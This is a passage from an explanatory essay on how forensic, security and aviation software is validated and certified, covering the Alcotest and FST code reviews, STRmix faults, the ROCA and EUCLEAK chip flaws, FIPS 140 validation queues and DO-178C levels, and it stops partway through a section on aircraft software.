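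An accreditor may have judged the laboratory competent, but a laboratory can keep its accreditation after it stops being competent. WTOP's *New report faults DC crime lab's internal oversight — and prosecutors* (2022) reports the local auditor's finding that internal oversight at Washington's crime laboratory was broken long before the laboratory lost its accreditation in 2021. Finally, a judge decides whether to admit the evidence. In the New Jersey and New York cases below, the test was whether the relevant scientists generally accepted the method as reliable.

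None of these steps necessarily includes a review of the source code. An examiner can complete them all by black-box testing, which means feeding in known samples and checking the results. If an instrument repeatedly measures known samples correctly, it matters little how it does so. This is a good argument for black-box testing, but it applies only to the conditions the examiner tries.

### How a breath test becomes a number

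The best-documented code review of an approved instrument appears in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), which concerned Draeger's Alcotest 7110 breath tester.

An officer first watches the driver for 20 minutes, because alcohol left in the mouth would inflate the reading. The instrument tests the room air and then a vapour with a known alcohol concentration of 0.10%. The test can continue only if the instrument measures the vapour at between 0.095% and 0.105%. The driver then blows twice. For each breath, the instrument measures the alcohol twice, once by the infrared light it absorbs and once by the electricity it produces in a fuel cell. The instrument converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol at a fixed ratio of 2,100 to 1, which underestimates the true figure for most people.

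The test produces four readings. If they agree closely enough, the instrument reports the lowest and drops the third decimal, so 0.089% becomes 0.08%. If they don't, the driver blows a third time. In New Jersey a result of 0.08% or more is enough to convict.

A software setting called the tolerance determines how closely the readings must agree. In one of the court's examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, with a mean of 0.086. Under the rule the court adopted, each reading must lie within 0.005 of the mean or within 5% of it, whichever is wider. The acceptable range here is 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 reading falls outside it and the driver should blow again. New Jersey's software at the time allowed twice as much variation, from 0.076 to 0.096. It would have accepted all four readings and reported 0.08%, making the driver guilty.

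### The code review in New Jersey

The tolerance had doubled because of a mistake in an earlier approval. A lower court had accepted the Alcotest with an older version of the software but inadvertently described the tolerance as twice as wide as it was. The director of the state's forensic laboratory knew that the court's statement was mathematically wrong, but he had Draeger reprogram the instrument to match it, partly because critics had complained about how often the instrument required a third breath. Third breaths almost disappeared with the new version.

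Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest, and more than 10,000 drunk-driving cases went on hold, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013). Draeger at first refused to hand over its code. The state had also limited its own ability to investigate, because its contract with Draeger prohibited "reverse engineering", according to Seton Hall Law's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010). The hearings therefore relied on black-box tests, and after four months a retired judge found the Alcotest reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and in 2007 the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a review of the code by independent software firms.

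The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors. He criticised the code's outdated style, the heavy use of variables shared across the program and the lack of any recognisable design standard. The state and Draeger replied that most of these were matters of taste.

Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the most serious fault. A third breath brings the number of readings to six, but the programmer had set aside space for only four. The overflow altered the second fuel-cell reading. If that was the lowest valid reading, the instrument skipped it and reported the next lowest, to the driver's disadvantage. Black-box tests could easily miss this, because it happens only when the first two breaths disagree and a third is taken. The wider tolerance had also hidden the fault, because hardly any drivers gave a third breath under the new software, though perhaps 5% would ordinarily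 need one.

Neither of the independent experts who reviewed the code noticed how the program adjusted for aging fuel cells, which begin to read low. The adjustment made the two measurements partly dependent on each other, although Draeger had promoted them as "completely independent". The court learned of the adjustment from Draeger's programmer.

In March 2008 the court ruled that the Alcotest was generally reliable. It found the fuel-cell adjustment scientifically sound and declined to impose any programming standard because it believed only the overflow could produce a wrong report. The instrument had printed all six readings correctly, so prosecutors could recalculate the affected results. But the court ruled that results outside the proper tolerance could not prove guilt on their own. It wrote that "zealousness in ridding our roads of drunk drivers" could not override fairness to the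 accused.

The court also ordered that, for future software, only Draeger could alter the code, every printed result had to state the software version, and the state had to give the public detailed notice of any revision. Such notice would probably have exposed the doubled tolerance years earlier. The court was "confident" that the review had revealed the code's errors, but that seems optimistic because two expert readers had overlooked a whole calculation.

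Drivers returned to the court in 2013, arguing that the state had neither revised the software as ordered nor built a proper database of results. They lost, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

Reading an instrument's code does not reveal whether someone set it up badly. Technicians calibrate an Alcotest with heated solutions of known strength, and the amount of alcohol in the vapour depends on the temperature. If the thermometer is wrong, the calibration will be wrong, and later checks with equally faulty equipment may not reveal the error. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a case in which the approved model and its code had not changed, but nobody had checked the calibration temperature with a thermometer traceable to national standards. The retired judge who heard the evidence concluded that skipping this step undermined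 every later test on the machine, and the court accepted his findings.

Draeger has since discontinued the 7110. When New Jersey began replacing it with the Alcotest 9510, the state had to go back to court because the approval in *Chun* covered only the older model. The New Jersey Supreme Court issued an order in that case, *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham*.

### How DNA software compares two explanations

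A breath tester is easier to check than DNA software because anyone can mix a solution with exactly 0.10% alcohol and test the instrument against it.

A DNA profile records which variants, called alleles, a person has at about 15 places in the genome, called loci. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent. A gun that several people have handled may carry a mixture with so little DNA that some alleles go undetected, which is known as drop-out, while stray ones appear. Probabilistic genotyping software takes these possibilities into account and compares two explanations of the mixture. It divides the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed by the probability if an unknown person did. The result is the likelihood ratio:

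LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) / P(evidence | someone else did)

Suppose a sample contains DNA from a victim and one other person, and shows alleles A, B and C at one locus. The victim has A and B, so the other person must have supplied C. Each allele has a frequency of 10% in the population. If no alleles drop out, DNA from the victim and a suspect with A and C would produce this result with a probability of 1. An unknown person would fit if they had C and C (1% of people), A and C (2%) or B and C (2%), which adds up to 5%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.05 = 20.

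A suspect with C and D would be excluded if drop-out were impossible, because D is missing from the sample. But if each of the other person's alleles has a 10% chance of going undetected, and the suspect is that person, the probability of detecting C and missing D is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Drop-out also makes more strangers possible contributors, since the 14% of people who have C and some allele other than A, B or C now fit. The probability of the sample if a stranger contributed becomes 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.09, or about 0.059.

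| Suspect's alleles | Chance that an allele goes undetected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0% | 20 |
| C and D | 0% | 0 |
| C and D | 2% | 0.4 |
| C and D | 10% | 1.5 |

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 supports the defence. For the same suspect and sample, a different drop-out rate can change which side the evidence favours, and that rate may be hard to find in the code.

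The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so five loci with ratios of 20 each give a combined ratio of 3.2 million. Errors multiply too, so a program that overstated the ratio by 50% at each of 15 loci would overstate the combined ratio by a factor of more than 400.

In *The People v. John Wakefield*, a murder case that the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2022, analysts could use only four of 15 loci from the back of the victim's collar. They calculated a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person would fit the DNA found there. TrueAllele, a commercial program, also used the faint signals that the analysts had to ignore, and calculated a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion. Even a ratio that large is not the probability of guilt. The defense's own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar but testified that it could have got there indirectly.

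Nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, even one made in a laboratory. A validation study can show that the ratio is usually above 1 for people who contributed DNA and below 1 for people who did not, but not whether a ratio of 156 should have been 15. Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, describes a case in which its program and a competitor, STRmix, gave different answers on the same evidence. The company says that STRmix used only about a tenth of the data and that changing the data threshold could move STRmix's ratio across 12 orders of magnitude. It maintains that both programs were right, but that would not much help a jury decide how strong the evidence was.

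The code can also correctly implement a model that doesn't fit the case. Most of these programs assume that the people in a mixture are unrelated. In a validation of STRmix, Signature Science (2025) found that relatives in a mixture can inflate the likelihood ratio.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's medical examiner's office built its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). The office validated it on 439 DNA mixtures, each from two or three people, and the state's Commission on Forensic Science approved it based on that study. In April 2011 the office began using FST, found a mathematical problem that could skew results, and took the program offline to rewrite part of the code. The office resumed casework with FST that summer without telling the commission about the change or repeating the full validation, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals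 New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

The new code dropped a locus if the alleles in the sample made up at least 97% of all the alleles in any one of four population groups. Such a locus is usually weak evidence, because nearly anyone would fit, but it can clear a suspect who has one of the few alleles missing from the sample. FST did not report that it had dropped any loci.

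Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) report in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* that the office compared the old and new versions on 12 samples, only two of which lost a locus. In 2013 the office added four more samples to the check, and none of them triggered the new code.

Defence lawyers suspected a problem before they could see the code. CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre, carries an account of one team that wrote its own version of FST from the published description and ran it on the validation data. The two programs often gave the same answers but sometimes didn't, and the team couldn't tell which was wrong.

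In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge, ordered the office to give FST's code to the defence in a gun possession case. FST had given a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, read the code and found the function that dropped loci. By then the office had used FST in about 1,350 cases over more than five years.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran FST with and without the function on the office's own validation samples. Of the 439 samples, 104 (23.7%) lost at least one locus. The office had argued that the commission didn't need to know about the change because it "did not affect the methodology". That is hard to accept, because the change altered the calculation for almost a quarter of the samples on which the approval was based.

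The effect on innocent people is less clear. The researchers made 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected samples and 700 people who had not contributed to them. The function turned five correct results into false links to a sample, but it also removed about as many, and the paper counts 23 false links for each version. These totals give little support for the skew towards including innocent people that the paper describes. Adams and two defence lawyers are among its co-authors. Even if the total stays the same, a change can seriously harm a person it newly implicates.

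Of the 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed DNA to the sample, 36 (2.9%) moved to a different category, such as from "strong" to "moderate" support. If the office had checked one comparison for each of its 12 samples, it would have had only about a 30% chance of including such a case.

Trial judges had meanwhile admitted FST, often because the state had approved it. In *People v Williams* (2020), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals called that approval an "insular endorsement" that could not replace scrutiny by other scientists. Only the medical examiner's office had developed and used FST, and it employed some of the reviewers who approved the program. The majority ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on FST's reliability, but upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

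The case also involved the office's method of copying tiny amounts of DNA. About ten trial courts had accepted the method, but their decisions relied on a single earlier ruling, which was based on the office's internal studies. Together, those decisions therefore provided little more information about the method than one decision would have.

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore agreed that there should have been a hearing but objected to the majority's tone. She regarded the state's reviewers as highly qualified and their approval as strong evidence. She dated that approval to July 2011, which is hard to reconcile with casework beginning in April. Her defence of the reviewers may be fair, but they could not evaluate a change that nobody had told them about.

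### Coding errors in STRmix

The medical examiner's office replaced FST with STRmix, a commercial program from Australia and New Zealand. STRmix's developers publish a list of known faults, *Summary of miscodes*, which was last updated in May 2024 and describes 15 faults that affected the likelihood ratio.

The best-documented fault in the DNA software came to light in December 2014, when Queensland's state laboratory raised a case with the developers. The fault could occur only in mixtures that analysts had assigned to three or four people, and only under an unusual combination of conditions that the developers had not specifically tested. The developers issued a corrected version within a week.

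STRmix (2016) gives figures for two of the laboratories involved:

| Laboratory | Checked | Affected or needing review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic Science South Australia | about 17,000 calculations | 15 | All 15 moved in the defendant's favour; the laboratory reissued five statements |
| ESR, New Zealand | about 3,700 profiles | 7 | Five fell by one order of magnitude and two by one verbal category; it reissued none |

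In one South Australian calculation, the ratio fell from about 13 million to 500,000, which would probably not change a jury's mind. In another, it fell from 2, which is very weak support for the prosecution, to 1, which is none. The developers say that very few of the changed results came from outside Queensland, but they give no count for Queensland itself. The two low rates therefore leave out the state most affected by the fault.

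The developers replied that they knew of no false inclusions or retrials in Australia or New Zealand. They argued that with so many people checking the code, any remaining errors were probably small and rare. The history partly supports them, since an outside laboratory found the first fault by repeating calculations by hand. It could do this because the developers publish their formulas.

Updates can also introduce faults. One fault on the list appeared when the developers began sorting contributors by how much DNA each had left. Another arose when the number of calculation steps exceeded about 2.15 billion, and in rare cases it could make a real contributor look like a non-contributor. The developers corrected it, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A laboratory that had validated the corrected version could not assume that the next version was still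 correct.

A public list of faults, such as the one for STRmix, lets a defence lawyer check whether the version used in a client's case had a fault that mattered. The test report on VotingWorks's voting system doesn't allow this kind of check, because it records only that the maker corrected all deficiencies. But STRmix's developers compile their list themselves and decide which faults to include.

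The US standards institute NIST does this job independently for the tools that investigators use to copy and search seized computers and phones. It tests the tools and publishes the results, including faults, but does not certify them. A police examiner can then use a tool for what it does well and choose another where it fails. A certificate would reduce the same results to a pass or a fail. But someone has to read the reports, and the results for one version may not hold for the next.

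### Who may read the code

Vendors of DNA software usually treat their code as a trade secret, and courts disagree about when a defendant may see it. Wakefield asked for TrueAllele's code and did not get it. The New York Court of Appeals relied on about 25 validation studies and ruled that source code was not a witness he had a right to cross-examine. He could question Mark Perlin, who developed the program. The court also noted that Wakefield had never formally shown why his case required the code.

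Perlin had taken part in most of those studies. Laboratories had carried out four independently, but two of those came from the New York State Police, whose laboratory was adopting the program. Judge Jenny Rivera accepted the conviction on the other evidence but argued that TrueAllele could not count as generally accepted while independent experts were unable to examine its code. A New Jersey appeals court had taken a similar view in 2021 and ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and what they may reveal.

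Validation and code review find different faults, so neither can fully replace the other. The studies of TrueAllele are good evidence that it usually separates contributors from other people. Such studies would not necessarily reveal an overflow that occurs only after a third breath, or a function that discards data without reporting it. Someone reading the code could find both, but would learn little about whether the model suits a mixture of DNA from two brothers.

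Secrecy also weakens the argument that users will catch errors. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that the medical examiner's office had set out to harm defendants, but they doubt that it would have disclosed the problem without the code review. They argue that public laboratories should favour suppliers that open their code and records of known bugs to inspection, and should refuse contracts that forbid outside testing. They also suggest paying outsiders to find faults. A laboratory has more power to demand such openness before it buys a program than a defendant does years later.

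A protective order that hides a vendor's code from competitors may also hide the code's faults from other defendants. Caproni ruled in July 2016 that FST's code was relevant, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*, but lifted her protective order only in October 2017, after ProPublica asked her to. In between, Adams could not freely discuss his findings with lawyers in the other cases. A court could instead protect the code and publish the faults, as New Jersey's did in *Chun*.

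Even with full access, adversarial review reaches few cases. A defendant has to contest the evidence and find the money for an expert, and one who pleads guilty may never learn that the software was in doubt. Experts for either side also have an interest in the outcome, as they did in the lawsuit over Georgia's voting machines. But each side can question the other's experts in court, and in New Jersey, questioning the manufacturer's witness revealed a serious fault.

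## Security certificates for chips and encryption software

Makers of security chips who want a high-level certificate give their code to a laboratory before selling the chips, whereas the makers of breath testers and DNA programs fought to keep outsiders away from theirs. These chips sit in passports, bank cards, laptops and the small devices people plug in to log on to websites. Each chip holds a secret key and has to protect it even from a thief who has the device in hand. Criminals and researchers have reasons to look for a way in, so a fault the laboratory misses is more likely to be found than a fault in a clinic's records software.

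### What the two schemes cover

Common Criteria is an international standard under which a vendor can have almost any security product certified, from a chip to a database. The vendor first writes a "security target", which describes the product and the security requirements it should meet. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor sends this document and supporting evidence to a private laboratory, which checks that the two agree, runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. A national body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), then decides whether to issue a certificate. Other countries in the Common Criteria recognition arrangement recognise the certificate.

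There are seven assurance levels, and higher levels require more evidence and closer examination. A separate scale from 1 to 5 grades the search for vulnerabilities. An evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

A high assurance level does not make the claims broader. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, where most buyers would expect an attack. A buyer has to read the security target to find this assumption.

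FIPS 140 is a narrower US standard for encryption modules, the chips or software that encrypt data and manage the keys. Accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint US and Canadian government programme reviews their reports, as NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains. US federal agencies must use validated modules, so a vendor without validation loses a very large customer. One module may be used in hundreds of products.

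### Faults found before sale

NIST has published figures on how often its laboratories found security flaws, which are missing for voting machines and medical devices. The 2002 figures come from Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002), and the 2011 figures come from two NIST handouts, *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and *ITL’s Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

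| Share with security flaws when laboratories tested them | 2002 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption modules | 80 of 164 (49%) | 61% |
| Individual encryption algorithms | 88 of 332 (27%) | 8% |

These figures are old, and FIPS 140-3 has since replaced the version of the standard that laboratories used in 2011. They are still the best direct evidence from any of these regimes that testing before sale catches real faults. The flaws in 2002 involved physical security, random numbers and the handling of keys, which all matter a great deal in an encryption product. During testing, vendors corrected the flaws counted in 2011.

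The fall in algorithm flaws is encouraging because the prospect of a test may have led more developers to check their own work before paying a laboratory. They can do this because an algorithm has a right answer for every input. But NIST does not explain the fall, and vendors may instead have reused more code that had already passed.

NIST concluded in 2011 that without such testing, a federal agency would have had less than a 50 percent chance of getting encryption that worked properly. This assumes that vendors would have sold the same products without testing. Some may have relied on the laboratory to find faults that they would otherwise have looked for themselves.

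The 61% also doesn't show how many flawed modules passed, because that depends on what share of flawed modules the laboratories caught. If they caught 90%, then about 68% of all modules arrived with a flaw (0.61/0.9) and 7% left with one that nobody had noticed. If they caught 70%, then 87% arrived with a flaw and 26% left with an unnoticed one.

### Two flaws in certified chips

In 2017 Czech researchers reported that software in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon produced weak keys. Someone who knew only the public half of a key pair, which its owner shares freely, could eventually have worked out the private half and signed documents in the owner's name. The flaw, which the researchers called ROCA, had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both schemes, according to their own page, CRoCS's *ROCA*. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers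 Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimates that at least a billion chips had the flaw.

Estonia was badly exposed because Estonians use their identity cards to log in and sign documents for nearly 5,000 public and private services. On 3 November 2017 the police suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 of the country's 1.3 million cards. By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, including 95% of those in electronic use, and the government revoked the certificates on almost 300,000 others. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports no known case of abuse.

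Estonia avoided worse harm partly because it had prepared. Cardholders could install the fix from a home computer, and the cards already contained other encryption software they could switch to. Spain's police also had to deactivate the certificates on cards made since April 2015, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

Estonia's government did not learn of the flaw until late August 2017, when the Czech researchers reported it. The country's former president, Toomas Hendrik Ilves, said that Infineon had known since February and that neither Infineon nor the card's manufacturer had told the government. Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the company immediately informed its customers, which may be true of the firms that bought its chips directly.

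An Austrian firm had sent a memo to all EU countries in June, naming two affected products. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from those two products through references in their certificates. They found more than 100 related certificates, but not the Estonian card's. That card used a different certified chip with the same faulty software, so only someone who knew to look for the software would have made the connection.

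Seven years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw in Infineon's encryption software. Roche used it to recover the secret key from a YubiKey, a popular login device. A thief could use that key to make a working copy of the device, but would need the original for a few minutes, expensive equipment and a good deal of skill. Swissbit, which sells an affected login device, rated the flaw's severity 4.9 out of 10 in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024). Roche advises people to keep using these devices because they protect against fake login pages, a much more common danger.

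Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. The laboratories could read the source code, while Roche had to work out from the outside what the chip was doing.

### How much 80 evaluations are worth

If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. So either each evaluation was very unlikely to find the flaw or the evaluations were far from independent, and probably both. Common Criteria allows a laboratory to reuse results from an earlier evaluation, and the same laboratory usually re-examines a product when its certificate comes up for review. Different laboratories would also have known the same published attacks. The 80 certificates therefore gave buyers much less assurance than 80 fresh examinations would have.

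In fairness to the evaluators, a certificate covers stated claims and a stated level of attacker effort, not every attack invented later. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* makes this argument about ROCA, noting that BSI had certified the function and that no mathematical weakness was known or came to light during certification. Roche also cites earlier researchers who considered the type of calculation that EUCLEAK exploits safe because nobody had published an attack on it.

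This defence is more convincing about the method of attack than about the effort it required. Security chips are meant to resist a skilled, well-equipped attacker who has the device, and EUCLEAK requires that kind of attacker. ROCA did not require the device. A high-level certificate is therefore good evidence that a chip resists the methods evaluators knew at the time, but much weaker evidence that it resists methods researchers publish five years later.

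Janovsky and colleagues also object that vendors pay the laboratories. Neither flaw is evidence that these payments made a laboratory lenient. A laboratory with no financial interest could have missed both flaws, since it would have known the same literature.

### What thousands of certificates show

ROCA and EUCLEAK are only two cases, but the sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has tried to examine all Common Criteria certificates. For the 2023 study, its software collected the documents for 5,356 certificates and matched product names and versions to the US government's public vulnerability database. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

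The researchers found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or 7%. That is a minimum, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any entry in the database. About half of those had a vulnerability, but the share among all certified products is probably lower, since products tend to enter the database after someone reports a fault. They left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis because the smartcard industry rarely uses the database.

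The study's most useful result is that products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average, but almost as many of them. The rank correlation with assurance level was −0.28 for severity and −0.02 for the number of vulnerabilities, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation with severity was slightly stronger, at −0.34, for the part of the evaluation in which the laboratory itself looks for vulnerabilities.

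This suggests that closer examination removes the worst faults and leaves many smaller ones. It isn't proof, because vendors who pay for a high certification level may also build simpler products or employ better engineers. The same caveat applies to the AI medical devices that had clinical studies. The most common types of fault were also much the same as in open-source software, most of which is uncertified.

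A second study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), looked at how certified products depend on each other. A smartcard maker typically buys a certified chip, adds its own software and gets the combination certified without testing the chip again. The study found that a dozen components, all chips, underlie more than 10% of all certified products. One of the most widely used was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, and 77 other products relied on it directly or indirectly.

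This arrangement saves money and lets the laboratory concentrate on what is new, but one missed fault can spread to dozens of certificates. A maker can also misuse a sound component. In another case from the 2023 study, a certified chip came with two sets of encryption functions, one protected and one faster but unprotected. The maker of a certified smartcard seems to have chosen the fast ones by mistake. The certificates did help researchers work this out, because they recorded which parts the card contained.

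Germany and the Netherlands try to limit the spread of old faults by requiring a fresh evaluation of the oldest part of such a product every 18 months. In the Netherlands, 1% of references to older parts broke this rule, compared with 23% in Germany, though some German re-evaluations may have taken place without being published. The researchers also saw vendors respond to a newly discovered vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered instead of repairing the product. This is sometimes reasonable, for example if nobody can update the part, but a buyer who checks only for a valid certificate won't notice the difference.

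### Certified code or repaired code

Both schemes certify a product in a fixed version and configuration, so when a vendor repairs a flaw, the repaired version is uncertified. Under Common Criteria, the vendor can cover minor changes with a "maintenance update", but a significant change requires a full evaluation.

Maintenance updates don't always bring a prompt repair. The 2023 study examined 25 that were issued after a vulnerability in the certified product became public. One left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another repaired three flaws three years after certification, although all three were already public when the product was certified. In several, the vulnerability was declared outside the certificate's scope, and the reasons were given only in a confidential report.

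The main problem with FIPS 140 has been the queue for government review. The sec-certs website records each module's status daily. The figures below come from its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module and its entry for an Amazon module, both of which reached the final stage in early summer 2026. The figures combine stages that seem to have changed only in name in March 2026.

| Days spent | Intel | Amazon |
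|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 250 | 329 |
| Under review | 50 | 25 |
| Laboratory answering comments | 40 | 9 |
| Government considering the answers | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 341 | 377 |

Each module thus waited eight to eleven months for a review that took four to seven weeks. The government may not be to blame for the whole wait, because a review cannot start until the laboratory has paid a fee, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

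Suppose a vendor learns of a serious flaw in a validated module on 1 March and releases a repaired version on 15 March. A laboratory takes three months (an invented figure) to test it and submits its report on 15 June. If the change needs a full review and that takes as long as Intel's did, the validation arrives on 22 May of the following year, more than 14 months after the repair. A vendor that releases a new version every three months will have released four more by then. Without the wait for a reviewer, Intel's review would have taken 91 days. At that pace, the validation would still arrive in mid-September, six months after the repair.

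During those months, a federal agency has to choose between validated code with a known flaw and repaired code that has not been validated. Georgia's officials put off a voting-machine update that was already certified, whereas here the agency is waiting for the certificate. On security grounds, the agency should usually install the repair, because the old version's tests do not make it safe once someone has published a way to attack it. Repairs can introduce new faults, as STRmix's developers found, but an unknown fault is normally less dangerous than one attackers have read about. Waiting is easier to justify for a flaw like EUCLEAK, where the attacker has to steal the device first.

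A certificate can also become outdated because the standard changes, even if the product does not. According to slides by Lawlor (2025) of the test laboratory Lightship Security, all validations under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to expire on 22 September 2026, and vendors could no longer submit updated versions under it. Twelve days before that date, sec-certs' *Modules In Process* listed 198 modules still going through validation.

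### Attempts to shorten the wait

The programme began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 in 2022, but by February 2024 only 19 had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. That month the programme announced interim validations for modules already in the queue. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* explains that these certificates lasted two years instead of five and offered less assurance, because reviewers examined the modules less rigorously.

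The two laboratories disagree about whether this helped. In late 2024 atsec considered the queue much improved, but Lawlor wrote a year later that interim certificates had not significantly reduced waiting times. Lawlor's figures support his view. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process, with about 15 people to handle them by his estimate. The programme had issued only seven validations in August and September, and at that rate it would have needed more than five years to clear the list.

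The programme then planned to give some simpler modules a more limited review, and aimed to clear the queue by mid-2026. The Intel and Amazon modules joined the queue before this change, so newer submissions may move faster. A year later the list had shrunk by only about 16%, although it also includes modules already under review.

NIST hopes automation will help more. Its status report describes validation as "heavily manual" (NIST, 2025), and a draft guide sets out a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a standard, machine-readable format (NIST, 2026). This should work well for tests with a right answer, such as checking an algorithm's output. It will help less where a reviewer has to judge whether a design protects its keys, and software that checks only for known problems would also have missed ROCA and EUCLEAK.

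A certifier could also approve a vendor's process for making repairs and check each repair after its release. The FDA's advance approval of planned changes is only a partial model, because a vendor cannot describe the repair of a flaw that nobody has found. The certifier would have to judge how well the vendor generally tests and distributes urgent patches, and be willing to withdraw approval if a patch turned out badly.

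A 2024 regulation created a common European Union scheme for Common Criteria certification. Only a national authority may certify products at the "high" assurance level, according to a BSI report. Vendors of these products therefore can't shop among private certifiers as implant makers can. BSI has since recertified two of the chip families on Roche's list under this scheme (BSI 2025; BSI 2026).

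BSI had also acted fairly quickly after EUCLEAK. Infineon had a working fix by late July 2024, and BSI issued three certificates that year for laptop security chips with the fixed software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. But most of the affected chips already in use cannot be updated. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, blocks firmware updates for security reasons. It moved new YubiKeys to its own encryption software in May 2024, but early customer reports in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* indicated that it was refusing to exchange individual customers' old ones.

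## Aircraft software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Infineon can have a chip certified once and sell it to dozens of card makers, but a company that writes aircraft software cannot get a certificate for the software alone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certifies only complete aircraft and engines. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that many dangerous situations have come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems.

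### How severity sets the amount of work

An aircraft maker first asks what would happen if each function stopped working, worked incorrectly or acted when it should not. A catastrophic failure is one that prevents safe flight and landing. The design must ensure that no single fault can cause one, and engineers generally aim for each such failure to occur at most once in a billion flight hours. Rushby shows how this figure could be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 possible catastrophic failures each, and each failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet can expect about one catastrophe in its lifetime (10⁷ × 100 × 10⁻⁹).

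The software standard, DO-178C, assigns software a level based on the worst failure it could lead to. Higher levels have more objectives, such as tracing each requirement to the code and the tests that cover it. People independent of the developers must do some of this work. Rushby's counts in the table are for the previous version, DO-178B. DO-178C made only modest changes to the core text, according to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*.

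| Level | Worst result of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | no figure | 28 |
| E | No effect | no figure | none |

At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In an invented example, a program raises the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft stop, if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has either armed the spoilers or selected reverse thrust. Four tests are enough:

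| Test | On the ground | Spoilers armed | Reverse thrust | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the arming, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. A weaker rule that required only one "yes" and one "no" would accept tests 1 and 2 alone, and those tests would miss a program that ignored reverse thrust. But engineers derive the tests from the requirements, so if the requirements don't cover a fault in the sensor that detects the ground, the program can pass all four tests and still be dangerous.

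### What the safety record can support

When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Software had also made flying safer. Accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground had once caused half of all aviation deaths, and systems that warn pilots of nearby terrain had largely eliminated such accidents.

Rushby, in *Explaining Certification*, considers the Airbus A320 family, which had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. Even that record is too short to confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours. For an analyst with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another *m* hours without a failure, after *n* hours without one, is *n*/(*n* + *m*). That is 50% for the next 100 million hours, but only about 9% for the next billion. Any greater confidence has to come from knowing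 how the developers wrote and checked the software.

The standard's objectives are about correctness, however, and it isn't obvious why meeting more of them should produce a particular failure rate. Rushby connects the two by splitting the risk:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is flawed) × P(failure | software is flawed)

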